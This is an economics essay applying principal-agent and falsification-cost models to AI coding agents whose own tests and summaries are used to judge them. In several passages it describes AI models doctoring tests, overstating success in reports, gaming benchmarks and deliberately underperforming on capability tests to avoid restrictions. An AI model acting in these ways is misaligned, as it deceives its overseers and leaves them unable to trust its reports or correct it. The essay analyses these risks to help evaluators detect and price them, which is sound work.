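# Agents that generate the performance measures used to judge them

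## Background: judging agents by their results

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a whole programming task with little help from a person. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a manager asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The agent reads the code, changes it, writes and runs tests for the change, and writes a summary saying that it found the cause and repaired the fault, and that all the tests pass. The manager reads the summary, glances at the list of passing tests and approves the change. She has judged the work only by results that the agent itself recorded.

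Work of this kind is now common. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call build tools, test frameworks and version control in a loop until the agents judge the task complete. They usually submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can inspect before merging it into the shared code. The paper cites a count that found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 per cent of about 128,000 active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) draws on a public collection of about 933,000 pull requests from five agents.

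Human programmers also test their own code, and did so long before AI. In the 391 Java projects that Milanese and colleagues compared, pull requests without a detectable agent changed test code about as often as those with one (59.4 against 60.1 per cent). But a reader learns little from knowing only that a test exists. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of agent-written pull requests, concludes that agents produce the outer structure of tests far more reliably than the part that checks whether the code did the right thing. Milanese and colleagues, however, found that within the same project, tests in agent-supported pull requests were more likely than developers' tests to contain such a check. A manager who sees only "all tests pass" cannot know whether the tests include one.

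### Principals, agents and signals

Economists would call the manager the principal and the coding agent the agent. A principal is the person or body that delegates work and bears the result. An agent is the person, firm or AI system that does the work. Agency loss is the value the principal loses because the agent's aims or information differ from the principal's.

The standard accounting comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They added up what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains after both, which they called the residual loss. It corresponds to agency loss. They argued that it generally can't be eliminated at no cost, and that it occurs wherever people work for one another, in universities and government bureaus as much as in firms. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent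 Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the term to AI systems, including those in which one language model assigns work to others.

Rauba and colleagues point out that watching an agent soon stops making sense, because once checking its steps takes longer than doing the task, the principal might as well have done the task. Reading a model's stated reasoning is quicker but not always reliable, since the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the action. Most principals therefore use outcome-based evaluation, which means they judge, pay or keep an agent based on measured results, without watching how it works.

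Their example is a gold mine. If the owner pays a flat wage, the miner slacks and the expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner, so the owner doesn't have to go underground to supervise. The expected profit rises to about $1,433, net of the bonus.

The miner cannot forge gold, so gold in the owner's hand is an exogenous signal, meaning evidence about performance that the evaluated agent cannot write or alter. The miner's written estimate of the seam would be an authored signal, meaning evidence that the evaluated agent writes or can alter. In the online shop example, the summary and the new tests are authored signals, while next month's customer complaints are exogenous. Whether a signal is authored depends on the agent's access to it, not on the agent's honesty. A truthful summary is still authored, and a test suite that a human colleague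 wrote years ago becomes authored as soon as the agent has permission to edit it.

### Why results normally limit the loss

A small model puts numbers on this. The agent chooses an effort e, at a cost to itself of e²/2, and the effort yields a true result worth e to the principal. (The square means that each further unit of effort costs more than the one before.) The agent can also falsify, that is, raise the reported result without raising the true one. Falsification, written m, costs the agent km²/2, where k is the falsification cost; a low k means that forging is cheap. The principal sees neither e nor m, only the report

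r = e + m,

and pays a fixed sum s plus b times r. The incentive slope b is what the agent gains for each extra unit of reported result. The agent therefore picks e and m to make

s + b(e + m) − e²/2 − km²/2

as large as it can.

The falsification term is a simple case of the more general model in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024). In that model, an agent can show its true score without lowering its payoff, but showing any other score lowers it by an amount that may depend on the agent's skill at gaming or its discomfort with lying. For a coding agent, k would have to reflect factors such as how hard it is to slip a doctored test past a reviewer, what happens to the agent if the reviewer notices, and any reluctance to lie that remains from its training.

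If k is so high that the agent never falsifies, then m = 0 and the report equals the true result. One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs it e, so it chooses e = b. When b = 1, the agent chooses e = 1, the work is worth 1, and the effort costs 1/2. The surplus is then 1/2, the highest possible, because e − e²/2 peaks at e = 1. With a slope of b = 1/2, the agent exerts half as much effort and the surplus is 3/8, for an agency loss of 1/8. With a flat wage, b = 0, the agent exerts no effort and the full 1/2 is lost.

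The fixed sum only divides the surplus. If the agent has no better alternative, the principal can set s at −1/2, charging the agent a fee for the right to keep the results, and so take the whole surplus herself. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes this as renting the technology to the agent. A risk-neutral agent who keeps whatever the work yields chooses the best level of effort without being monitored.

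Even when everyone is honest, risk lowers the surplus. Results usually depend on luck as well as effort, and most people dislike pay that swings with luck. In the linear model of Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) restates, the best slope falls to b = 1/(1 + ρσ²), where σ² measures the luck, ρ measures the agent's dislike of risk, and effort costs e²/2 as above. If ρσ² = 1, the slope is 1/2 and the surplus, after the cost of bearing the risk, is only 1/4. Setting ρ to zero restores b = 1 and a surplus of 1/2, which is useful because any loss that then appears must come from falsification.

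According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, Holmström and Milgrom favoured linear pay because agents find it harder to manipulate. A bonus that starts at a threshold gives people a reason to push results over it, whereas under linear pay every unit earns the same. Linear pay therefore protects against shuffling real results around but not against inventing them, since a unit of m earns b just as a unit of e does.

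### When the report no longer tracks the work

When k is moderate, the agent can earn b through both work and falsification. It will use both, because the first small amount of falsification costs almost nothing. A report of 1.2 might then consist of 1 unit of work and 0.2 of falsification, or the reverse, and the principal cannot tell which from r alone.

With b = 1, the principal receives e and pays out s + e + m, which leaves her with −s − m. If she set her fee assuming honest reports, she loses exactly m. Holmström's risk-neutral agent behaves well because he owns the output and so gains nothing by falsifying it. An agent whose pay depends on a report owns, in effect, only the report. Principals also use these reports to decide which agents to keep and which projects to fund, and those decisions will favour an agent who is good at falsifying reports as readily as one who is good at the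 work.

Holmström encountered this problem before he became an economist, when the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom hired him to run a large planning model that would advise top management on how to divide investment among 20 to 30 factories. The factories had to supply the data, and their staff wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own plans would be funded. The investment funds were enough of an incentive, even without a bonus for high numbers. After some months, he proposed abandoning the project. He also mentions the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

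More reports do little to solve this problem. The informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell each published in 1979, holds that an additional signal has value only if it carries further information about what the agent did. If an agent fills in ten dashboards from one invented figure, the other nine add nothing to the first, though a single bank statement might. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how large the losses could become once AI systems write nearly every report in an organisation.

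### What stands in for pay when the agent is an AI system

Language models don't earn a salary, so b needs another interpretation. The most direct one is training reward. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score depends on a report that the model can influence, then training has an incentive slope, which shapes the model's behaviour before any customer uses the system. Decisions about continued use can also create a slope. A company that keeps the agent with the best-looking dashboard and drops the rest applies a slope to the whole population of agents, even if no single agent ever adjusts to it. The idea that evaluation can create incentives as pay does predates language-model agents. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) treats the evaluation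 rule as the contract, to which agents respond by putting effort into whatever improves their evaluation.

For agents that persist over weeks, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) adds quantities that a principal can give or withdraw from one task to the next: a larger computing budget, a stronger underlying model, or wider permission to use tools. Su counts one of these as an incentive only if the principal can set it, the agent can observe it before acting, it depends on verified outcomes, and it changes what the agent can do or what it gets. A line in a prompt promising a reward doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a budget the agent cannot spend. A bonus based on the agent's own unverified claims also fails. Su calls it a mere transfer, because in Su's model the agent then claims success whatever happened. In the notation above, such a bonus is still an incentive to produce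 m.

The concept of effort also has to be adapted for AI agents. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) to spend on the task. Quality rises with spending but flattens out, and the agent switches models only once its share of the reward passes a threshold. The cost of effort is therefore a computing bill rather than fatigue. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that designers might build agents with no inclination to shirk, since most humans dislike work but a reward function need not include that dislike. But they also compare writing a reward function to writing a contract, which can't cover every contingency, and conclude that even if AI agents optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. An agent with no inclination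 to shirk could still falsify if the reward it learned from followed r.

The models assume only that behaviour responds to the measure, so they don't require an AI system to want anything. The result e = b holds for any process that settles where the score net of costs is highest, whether that process is deliberate calculation, training, or a firm replacing its low scorers. Whether a given system responds, and to which kind of incentive, is an empirical question, and the answers so far are mixed.

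Promises in a prompt seem to improve a model's work very little. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) identified which outcomes each of seven models preferred, then set the models writing and translation tasks in which a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Blind AI judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the exhortation had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So the models could do better work than they did by default, which is roughly what hidden effort means, but the offered outcomes did not lead them to do it.

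In 240 runs on two models, Su similarly found that telling the agent its bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. Giving it more resources raised success on scheduling tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, but these were a stronger model, a longer thinking budget and a second try after a failure, so the gain may come entirely from added capability rather than incentives. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that verbal incentives had no effect in the four tasks where it tested them, and distinguishes these from binding incentives, such as a penalty subtracted from the payoff. By contrast, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models' choices did shift with contracts and with what the other party could observe. In one of these, more deliberation moved the models' choices closer to what economic theory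 predicts.

The null results all concern prompts given to a model that was already trained. They don't measure how strongly training reward shaped that model, or how strongly its owners' choices about which model to keep will shape its successors. A company that writes "you are graded on accuracy" into a prompt may be adding an incentive with a slope of about zero to one that the developer set in training and that the company has never seen.

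## Models in which agents inflate the signals about themselves

An incentive slope can exist without a bonus or a training score. People often work hard because future employers will judge them by what they do now, a motive economists call career concerns. Holmström worked out its consequences in a 1982 essay, *Managerial Incentive Problems*, reprinted in a journal in 1999. Heinsalu corrected some mathematical errors in the essay in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

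### Career concerns in two periods

Suppose that nobody knows a worker's ability, a, not even the worker. In the first period she produces

y = a + e + ε,

where e is her effort, which costs her e²/2 as before, and ε is luck. Employers see y but none of its parts. Her first employer fixes her wage in advance, so effort earns her nothing straight away. In the second period employers compete for her, which pushes her wage up to their best estimate of her ability. (She makes no effort in that period, because no later employer is watching.)

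Employers estimate a worker's ability by subtracting the effort they expect from output and dividing the remainder between ability and luck. If ability varies between workers as much as luck does, the employers' prior knowledge and the new evidence are equally precise, so they attribute half of any surprise in output to ability. One more unit of output therefore raises the second wage by 0.5, a slope of b = 0.5, even though no contract includes a bonus. The worker chooses effort e = 0.5.

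Employers can work this out too. Say the average worker has an ability of 10 and this one produces 11.5. The employers subtract 0.5 for effort, see that the remaining 11 is 1 above average, and offer her 10.5. Her effort hasn't fooled them, but without it she would have produced 11, they would still have subtracted 0.5, and the offer would have been 10.25. She would have saved 0.125 in effort but lost 0.25 in pay. So she keeps making the effort, even though on average it does nothing for her reputation.

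Effort is at least useful. At e = 0.5 the surplus from it is 3/8, as it was with a bonus of slope one half. Falsification has no such benefit. Replace e with m, at a cost of km²/2, so that employers see a report r = a + m + ε. They still credit half of any surprise to ability, because inflation that they expect tells them nothing about her. The worker falsifies until the last unit costs what it earns, which gives

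m = 0.5/k.

Employers subtract 0.5/k from every report, so their estimate of ability is as accurate as it would be if nobody could falsify. The only loss is the cost of falsifying, km²/2, which comes to 0.125/k. With k = 1, the worker adds 0.5 to her report at a cost of 0.125. With k = 0.01, she adds 50 at a cost of 12.5. The total cost rises as k falls because the worker keeps falsifying until the last unit costs her 0.5. The average unit therefore costs 0.25 whatever k is, and a lower k means she adds more units. The worker bears this cost first, but if she has other options she will want a higher wage to cover it, so part of it reaches her employer.

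Employers would do better if they all gave reports less weight. Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the waste to a twenty-fifth. But once the reports are in, a weight of 0.5 still forecasts ability best, so an employer who stuck to 0.1 would offer too little to the workers with the best reports, and rivals would hire them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) likewise argues that a bank puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors if it deliberately underuses credit scores. Competing employers therefore can't commit to a lower weight, though a single principal sometimes can.

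### Jamming a rival's signal, or the stock market's

Signal jamming is hidden effort to shift a signal that observers use to infer something else. The observer can be a rival firm instead of an employer, and the aim can be to lower the signal. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) describes a new firm that enters a market and uses its early profits to decide whether to stay. The established firm secretly cuts its prices to reduce those profits, so that the entrant's prospects look poor. In older theories, the established firm cut prices to earn a reputation for toughness, but here everyone already knows what kind of firm it is, and the uncertainty is about the entrant's own prospects.

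Bolton, Brodley and Riordan describe in *Predatory Pricing* a version in which the established firm offers secret discounts so that the entrant concludes that demand for its product is low. An entrant that knew how much its rival stood to gain could estimate the discounts and add back the lost sales, just as employers subtract expected effort. The discounts would then no longer mislead the entrant, but the established firm couldn't safely stop them. If it did, an entrant that still added back the expected amount would overestimate its prospects and stay in the market.

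People don't always make this correction well. In *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, a laboratory experiment on market entry, players acting as the established firm jammed more when the future counted for more, as the theory predicts. But entrants also stayed out by mistake when the established firm had not jammed.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) applies the argument to share prices. In the model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up hidden investments, such as extra attention to clients or low prices that would win market share. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's earnings at a bad rate. Investors can't see the borrowing in any one firm because the accounts mix such investments with ordinary running costs. But they know that every firm borrows, and they deduct the right amount. Share prices are therefore correct, but the borrowing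 still makes the firms worth less than they could be.

The size of the distortion depends on three quantities: the fraction π of her shares that the manager will sell at today's price, the weight α that investors give current earnings when they forecast future ones, and the discount rate i. The manager borrows until the last extra dollar of earnings today costs

(1 + i)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/i)

dollars of earnings next year. If she sells no shares, this is 1 + i, which is the efficient level. Suppose instead that she sells a tenth of them, that the discount rate is 10 per cent and that α is 0.5. She then gives up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now, which means she turns down hidden investments that would return 80 per cent. With α near zero the figure drops to about $1.22. Stein expects start-ups to be closer to this end, because their current earnings are a poor guide to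 their future.

In Stein's model, investors deduct the inflation they expect, and managers inflate anyway because each takes that deduction as given. A firm that stopped inflating would still suffer the deduction and look worse than it was. Michael Jensen had argued that managers who care about the share price will not sacrifice the long run for it, since they can't systematically fool an efficient market. He also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment. Stein replied that prices would rise in his model too, because a manager who accepts only exceptionally profitable projects has good news whenever she announces one.

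The theory is hard to test, as Stein concedes, because the investments most at risk are the ones that accounts don't show. He offers one suggestive case, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices, which financed young technology firms through a subsidiary. Those firms' losses stayed out of Analog's income statement until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. Other things may have changed at Analog in those years, so the case does little more than show that the mechanism is plausible.

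### When observers cannot subtract the inflation

In all these models, the observers know how much the agent gains from inflating and what inflating costs. Without that knowledge, they can subtract only the average inflation from each report, and any difference between an agent's inflation and that average remains as noise.

The damage is larger if, in the worker's example, half the workers have k = 1, the other half have k = 1/7, and employers can't tell them apart. Employers who weigh every report by the same fraction now do best with a weight of 1/3. Workers with k = 1 add 1/3 to their reports, and those with k = 1/7, who find forging easier, add 7/3. Employers subtract the average, 4/3, which leaves the first group's reports too low by 1 and the second group's too high by 1. A worker in the second group therefore earns 2/3 more than one in the first with equal ability and luck. Reports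 now remove a third of the uncertainty about ability, down from half.

Employers learn less from reports in the mixed group because its workers differ in their skill at forging. If every worker had k = 1/4, which would leave average skill unchanged, all of them would add 2 to their reports, employers would subtract 2, and reports would again remove half of the uncertainty. Inflation would be higher than in the mixed group (2 against an average of 4/3), and so would waste (0.5 against about 0.22), but employers would know more. The amount of inflation is therefore a poor guide to how much it misleads employers.

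Uncertainty about motives has the same effect as uncertainty about costs. In Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia's 2000 model, a manager can bias the earnings report, and investors don't know her objective, so they can't adjust perfectly for the bias, as Nguyen summarises it in *Reporting Bias* (2015). Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues describe the result as noise in the report. Better knowledge of her motives makes the report more useful but can also increase the bias, because prices then react more strongly to the report, as *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains. There is some evidence that knowing the motives helps. After US rules in 2006 required firms to disclose more about executives' pay, the share prices of affected firms responded more strongly to their earnings reports.

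*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a more general model. Its agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the mixed group of workers, reports remove a third of the uncertainty, but this falls to about 24 per cent when the value of a good reputation doubles. If all the workers had the same k, doubling that value would increase the waste but leave the estimates as accurate as before.

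An agent's stakes also depend on who observes its actions. Frankel and Kartik find that showing these actions to more observers can make them less informative to existing observers. Feller and Schäfer describe a case in accounting, where employers use a company's financial report to judge its manager's talent. This gives the manager another reason to manipulate the report, so investors who are unsure how much she cares about her reputation learn less from it about the company.

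Gaming doesn't always make a measure less informative, though. In Brazil, similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. *Stakes and Signals* finds that higher stakes widened the score gap between rich and poor students, as one would expect if wealthier families paid for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. More generally, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), manipulation can improve a prediction if the people who manipulate easily also tend to have the outcome being predicted. In Brazil, whatever helped students prepare for the exam may also have helped them at university.

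### Evaluating a new AI model

The developer of a new AI model is such an agent. Customers and investors judge it by the benchmark scores it reports (results on standard sets of test problems), and they know that developers want high scores. If all developers inflated their scores by the same amount, customers and investors could subtract that amount and the ranking would be accurate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory publishes results and once from benchmarks that none of them reports. Laboratories have more reason to optimise for the published benchmarks, but the comparison gave no statistically significant evidence that they had done so or that they had reported scores selectively. The method also estimates how difficult each benchmark is, so inflation common to all developers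 would probably make the published benchmarks look easier without changing the capability estimates. The null result is therefore mildly reassuring about differences in inflation between developers, which would distort a ranking, but it provides little evidence about inflation that they share.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Before the release, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). If 27 variants were equally good and a developer published only the best score, luck alone would raise that score by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. Readers could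 correct for this if they knew how many variants the developer had tried. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as the employers facing the mixed group.

The model may also influence its own results, and an evaluator who suspects this can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists among its risks a model that deliberately underperforms on capability tests to avoid the restrictions that a high score would trigger. Skill at gaming may have been a harmless sign of talent among the Brazilian students, but it isn't harmless in a model. A model that finds a way around a coding test may well be a strong programmer, yet an evaluator who wants to know whether its reports are reliable should count the workaround against it.

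Evaluators can try to measure the missing quantities. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* estimates gaming costs by paying people to game parts of a decision rule and observing how much they respond to the incentive. An evaluator could likewise pay a team to raise a benchmark score by illegitimate means. But that would measure the team's k, and a new model might be much better at falsifying than the team or the previous model.

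Overstated reports are easier to correct once the model is in use. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so they probably differ less in motive and skill than thousands of human employees do. If a company checks a sample of their reports against evidence the model can't alter, and finds that they overstate success by a steady amount, it can subtract that amount from the other reports. The correction works only while the overstatement stays steady, and a new version of the model or an unfamiliar kind of task could change the amount.

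## What happens as falsifying a report becomes cheap

A company can subtract a steady overstatement from its agents' reports, but the size of the overstatement depends on the falsification cost k, which can fall. Doctoring a set of records used to take skill and time, but a language model can draft matching invoices, emails and test results in minutes. How much the company loses when k falls depends largely on whether it knows about the change.

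### A principal who knows the cost

In the model from the first section, the agent's report is r = e + m, its pay is s + br, and it picks effort e = b. One more unit of falsification also earns it b but costs km, so it picks m = b/k. The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort and the cost of the forging:

e − e²/2 − km²/2 = b − (b²/2)(1 + 1/k).

A principal who knows k chooses the slope that makes this largest, which is

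b = k/(1 + k),

and the surplus is then k/(2(1 + k)). She can keep all of it by setting the fixed sum s at −b/2, which leaves the agent just willing to accept. The table is an illustration made for this text, and its values of k are not estimates for any real agent.

| Falsification cost k | Best slope b | Real work e | Falsification m | Report r | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high for any forging | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
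| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.005 |

The report is 1 in every row, so someone who saw only the reports would notice no decline, even though the share of each report that reflects real work falls from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The principal expects forging when it is cheap, so she gives up incentives almost entirely. The most she can lose this way is the 0.5 that incentives would have brought her. If forging were free, she would set b = 0, pay nothing for reports and get no work, which is bad but no worse than having no reports. She would do better than the table shows if the agent did some work for a flat wage.

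In *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals*, Clausen (2011) considers an agent who can imitate the signs of effort perfectly and at no cost. The agent would rather imitate than work under any contract, so the principal offers none. The market disappears without anyone committing fraud, which can make the loss hard to see. A low rate of detected fraud in some line of work may therefore mean that forging is hard, or that it is so easy that principals have stopped paying for reports.

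### A principal who misjudges the cost

Now let the principal believe that k is 1 when it is really 0.01. She sets a slope of 0.5 and a fixed sum of −0.25, and she expects a report of 1. The agent does 0.5 units of work, as she hoped, and invents another 50. It reports 50.5 and collects 0.5 × 50.5 − 0.25 = 25. She has received work worth 0.5, so she ends at −24.5. (This calculation and its variants below are also illustrations made for this text.)

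Under this contract, the principal gets 0.5 − 0.25/k for any true value of k. She breaks even at k = 0.5, so she loses the whole benefit of delegating if forging is half as costly as she thought. As k approaches zero, her loss grows without limit.

Most real contracts cap pay. Suppose she pays nothing extra for reports above 1, so the agent can never collect more than 0.25. The agent now aims for a report of exactly 1 and produces it in the easiest way, with 0.01 units of work and 0.99 of falsification. Her loss shrinks to 0.24, about a hundredth of what it was. But the agent now does almost no real work, and the report is exactly what she expected. She would have known something was wrong if she had seen a report of 50.5, but a report of 1 gives her no reason to change the contract, so she may lose another 0.24 every time she renews it.

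Uncertainty about k also reduces the principal's expected gain. Suppose she must offer one linear contract that even an agent with k = 1 would accept, and she thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that k is 0.01 rather than 1. Her best slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.25, and her expected gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.126. If the chance is one in ten, the best slope is below 0.05 and the expected gain is 0.023. Both depend on the average of 1/k, which rises sharply with even a small chance that k is very low.

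### Pay that rises no faster than forging costs

Because the first small amount of falsification costs almost nothing in this model, the agent falsifies a little at any positive slope. The picture changes if every unit of falsification costs the same amount, c. Write w(r) for the pay that goes with a report r. An agent with a true result x gains by reporting x + m only if the extra pay exceeds cm, so it reports honestly whenever

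w(x + m) − w(x) ≤ cm

for every x and m. Pay may therefore never rise faster than c. If it costs ten cents to add a dollar to reported profit, a bonus can be at most ten cents per dollar. At that slope the agent does 0.1 units of work and the surplus is 0.095. As c goes to zero the pay schedule has to become flat, and the incentive to work goes with it.

The condition also rules out bonuses that start at a threshold, because pay jumps there. With c at ten cents, a $5 bonus for reaching a target would tempt anyone within $50 of the target to forge the difference. With linear pay, a slope slightly above c makes every further invented unit profitable, so the agent would keep inventing without limit, and the principal would do far worse than with a slope slightly below c.

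Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, proves that when the unit cost of forgery is constant, a principal can't gain by deliberately breaking the condition and accepting some forgery in return for stronger incentives. In his model, an entrepreneur can secretly borrow money and add it to the firm's reported profit. Suppose the profit is either 10 or 20, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the contract pays the entrepreneur 2 for reporting 10 and 15 for reporting 20. If the profit is 10, he borrows another 10, reports 20, collects 15, repays 11 and is left with 4. The financier keeps 5. If she instead promised him 4 for reporting 10, he would end up with as much as before, whether the profit was 10 or 20, so he would work just as hard but have no reason to borrow. After a profit of 10, she would then keep 6, because no interest would be paid.

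Lacker and Weinberg (1989) started this line of work in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* with a risk-sharing problem. One party has a safe income and doesn't mind risk, while the other has a risky income, dislikes risk and can falsify the outcome at a cost. Among contracts that give no reason to falsify, the best one sets a payment that is flat over a range of low incomes and then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income, so the two parties share gains and losses in that upper range. They also found that such a contract isn't always the best one available, since some optimal contracts lead the risk-averse party to falsify, though never at the very highest results.

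### Contracts that tolerate some falsification

The financier's repair fails when large lies cost more per unit than small ones. Suppose that borrowing 10 still costs 11 to repay, but borrowing 12 costs 15 and borrowing 2 costs only 2.1. Suppose also that the profit can be 8, for which the contract pays the entrepreneur 1. After a profit of 8, he would not borrow 12 to report 20, because the repayment would use up the 15 he collected. But to stop him from inflating a profit of 10 to 20, the repair pays him 4 for reporting 10. After a profit of 8, he can therefore borrow 2, report 10 and keep 1.9 instead of 1.

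Clausen credits Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (1995) and Keith Crocker and John Morgan (1998) with showing that if each further unit of falsification costs more than the last, the best contract induces falsification after almost every result. Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare studied a general agency problem in which both sides are risk-neutral, and Crocker and Morgan studied insurance claims by risk-averse people. In a related model of executive pay by Crocker and Joel Slemrod (2007), which Lauzier summarises, small lies cost so little that only completely flat pay prevents them, and flat pay gives executives no reason to work. The quadratic cost km²/2 has the same effect, and the principal in the table tolerates 0.5 units of forgery when k = 1 because eliminating it would also mean losing the agent's work.

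Lauzier adds that falsification can be worth tolerating even when it is expensive. A large bonus for the top result makes the agent work hard, so it usually achieves that result honestly and only occasionally has a shortfall to disguise. Tolerating falsification makes sense if the extra work is worth more than the resources occasionally wasted on it. This makes the evidence on executives harder to interpret. Researchers regularly find more earnings manipulation where managers have stronger incentive pay, and some read the correlation as a side effect of sensible contracts. Lauzier is uneasy with the implication that a healthy economy should expect a certain amount of fraud, and his result for constant costs shows that incentive pay alone doesn't lead to that conclusion.

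*Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) models a regulator who reimburses a firm's costs and sees the total, but can't separate true costs from padding. A firm with low true costs can pass itself off as a high-cost firm, so the regulator has to pay it extra to be efficient. Tolerating some padding reduces that extra payment, and firms with high true costs then pad the most. Bougheas and Worrall conclude that proof of padding isn't by itself proof of a breach of contract if the contract allowed for it. They also cite a 1984 audit by the US Department of Defense, which found contractors inflating their charges for spare parts and tools in over a third of cases. The overcharge came to only 6 per cent of the value of the equipment, so counting the padded bills would have made the problem look much worse than adding up the money.

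Clausen reaches the opposite conclusion, that the best contract deters all fraud, because his agents can't chain one lie to another. In his simplest example, a lazy agent always produces signal A, while a diligent one produces A, B or C with equal chances. The agent can replace an A with a fake B for free but can't fake a C. The best contract pays the same for A and B, and more for C. B is as good a sign of effort as C, but it earns no bonus because anyone can forge it. Paying the same for A and B removes the reason to forge a B, and it creates no new reason to lie, since no agent can fake an A. A principal who receives several kinds of evidence can therefore do better than lowering b for all of them. She can keep the reward for evidence that is still hard to forge and remove it from the rest.

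### Reports that nobody pays for

A principal often attaches no pay to a report but acts on it, for instance by releasing the software or funding the project. The agent may still exaggerate to sway her decision in its favour. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled the case where lying costs nothing, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost to lying, also called k but measured on a different scale from the k in the table.

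In his main example, the true result is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The principal wants to choose an action that matches it, while the agent wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Lying reduces the agent's payoff by k times the square of the lie's size. Agents with low results exaggerate, but the principal can work out by how much and correct for it. Agents with high results can't exaggerate enough to distinguish themselves from those below them, because the scale ends at 1. They all claim the top result, so the principal can't tell them apart.

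Solving Kartik's equations for a bias of 1/4 shows that, when k is 1, the principal can recover the exact result if it lies in the bottom 66 per cent of the range. That share falls to 12 per cent when k is 0.1, and to little more than 1 per cent when k is 0.01, where nearly every agent reports a perfect result.

When the lying cost is small, reports lose information because the scale has an upper limit. Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani showed in 2007 that if the scale has no upper limit, reports can still reveal the exact result however small the lying cost, as long as it isn't zero. This is why employers who all knew k could correct their workers' reports even when k was 0.01. Many reports on AI agents' work do have an upper limit. A coding agent can't claim anything better than that all its tests pass, so a principal who knows that agents exaggerate can't work out the true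 result from that claim.

If lying takes no effort and carries no penalty, only shared interests keep a report informative. Suppose the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent's bias is how far above the result it wants the principal's action to be. With no bias, the agent can tell the truth and the principal can believe it. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly convey only whether the result is above or below 0.3. The principal then acts on the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper. An agent whose result is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, midway between the two, so it has no preference. Agents with results on either side of 0.3 prefer to report their side truthfully. With a bias of 1/4 or more, no message carries any information.

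A principal in this position might do better to let the agent decide than to ask for a report. If she relies on the agent's message, her average squared error is 0.031. If the agent chooses the action, it overshoots by 0.1 every time, and the squared error is only 0.01. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that in this example, delegating the decision beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information. Kartik found that once lying is costly enough (k of 1/4 or more), the principal does better to keep the decision and ask for a report. So as forging becomes cheap, a principal whose agent nearly shares her aims has reason to delegate more and read fewer reports, though this is safe only if she is right about the agent's aims.

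### Tests that allow for forgery

A regulator who can't prevent falsification can sometimes design a test that accounts for it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study an agent who wants approval and can secretly alter what goes into the test. Their main example is car makers who fitted "defeat devices", software that lowered a vehicle's emissions only during tests.

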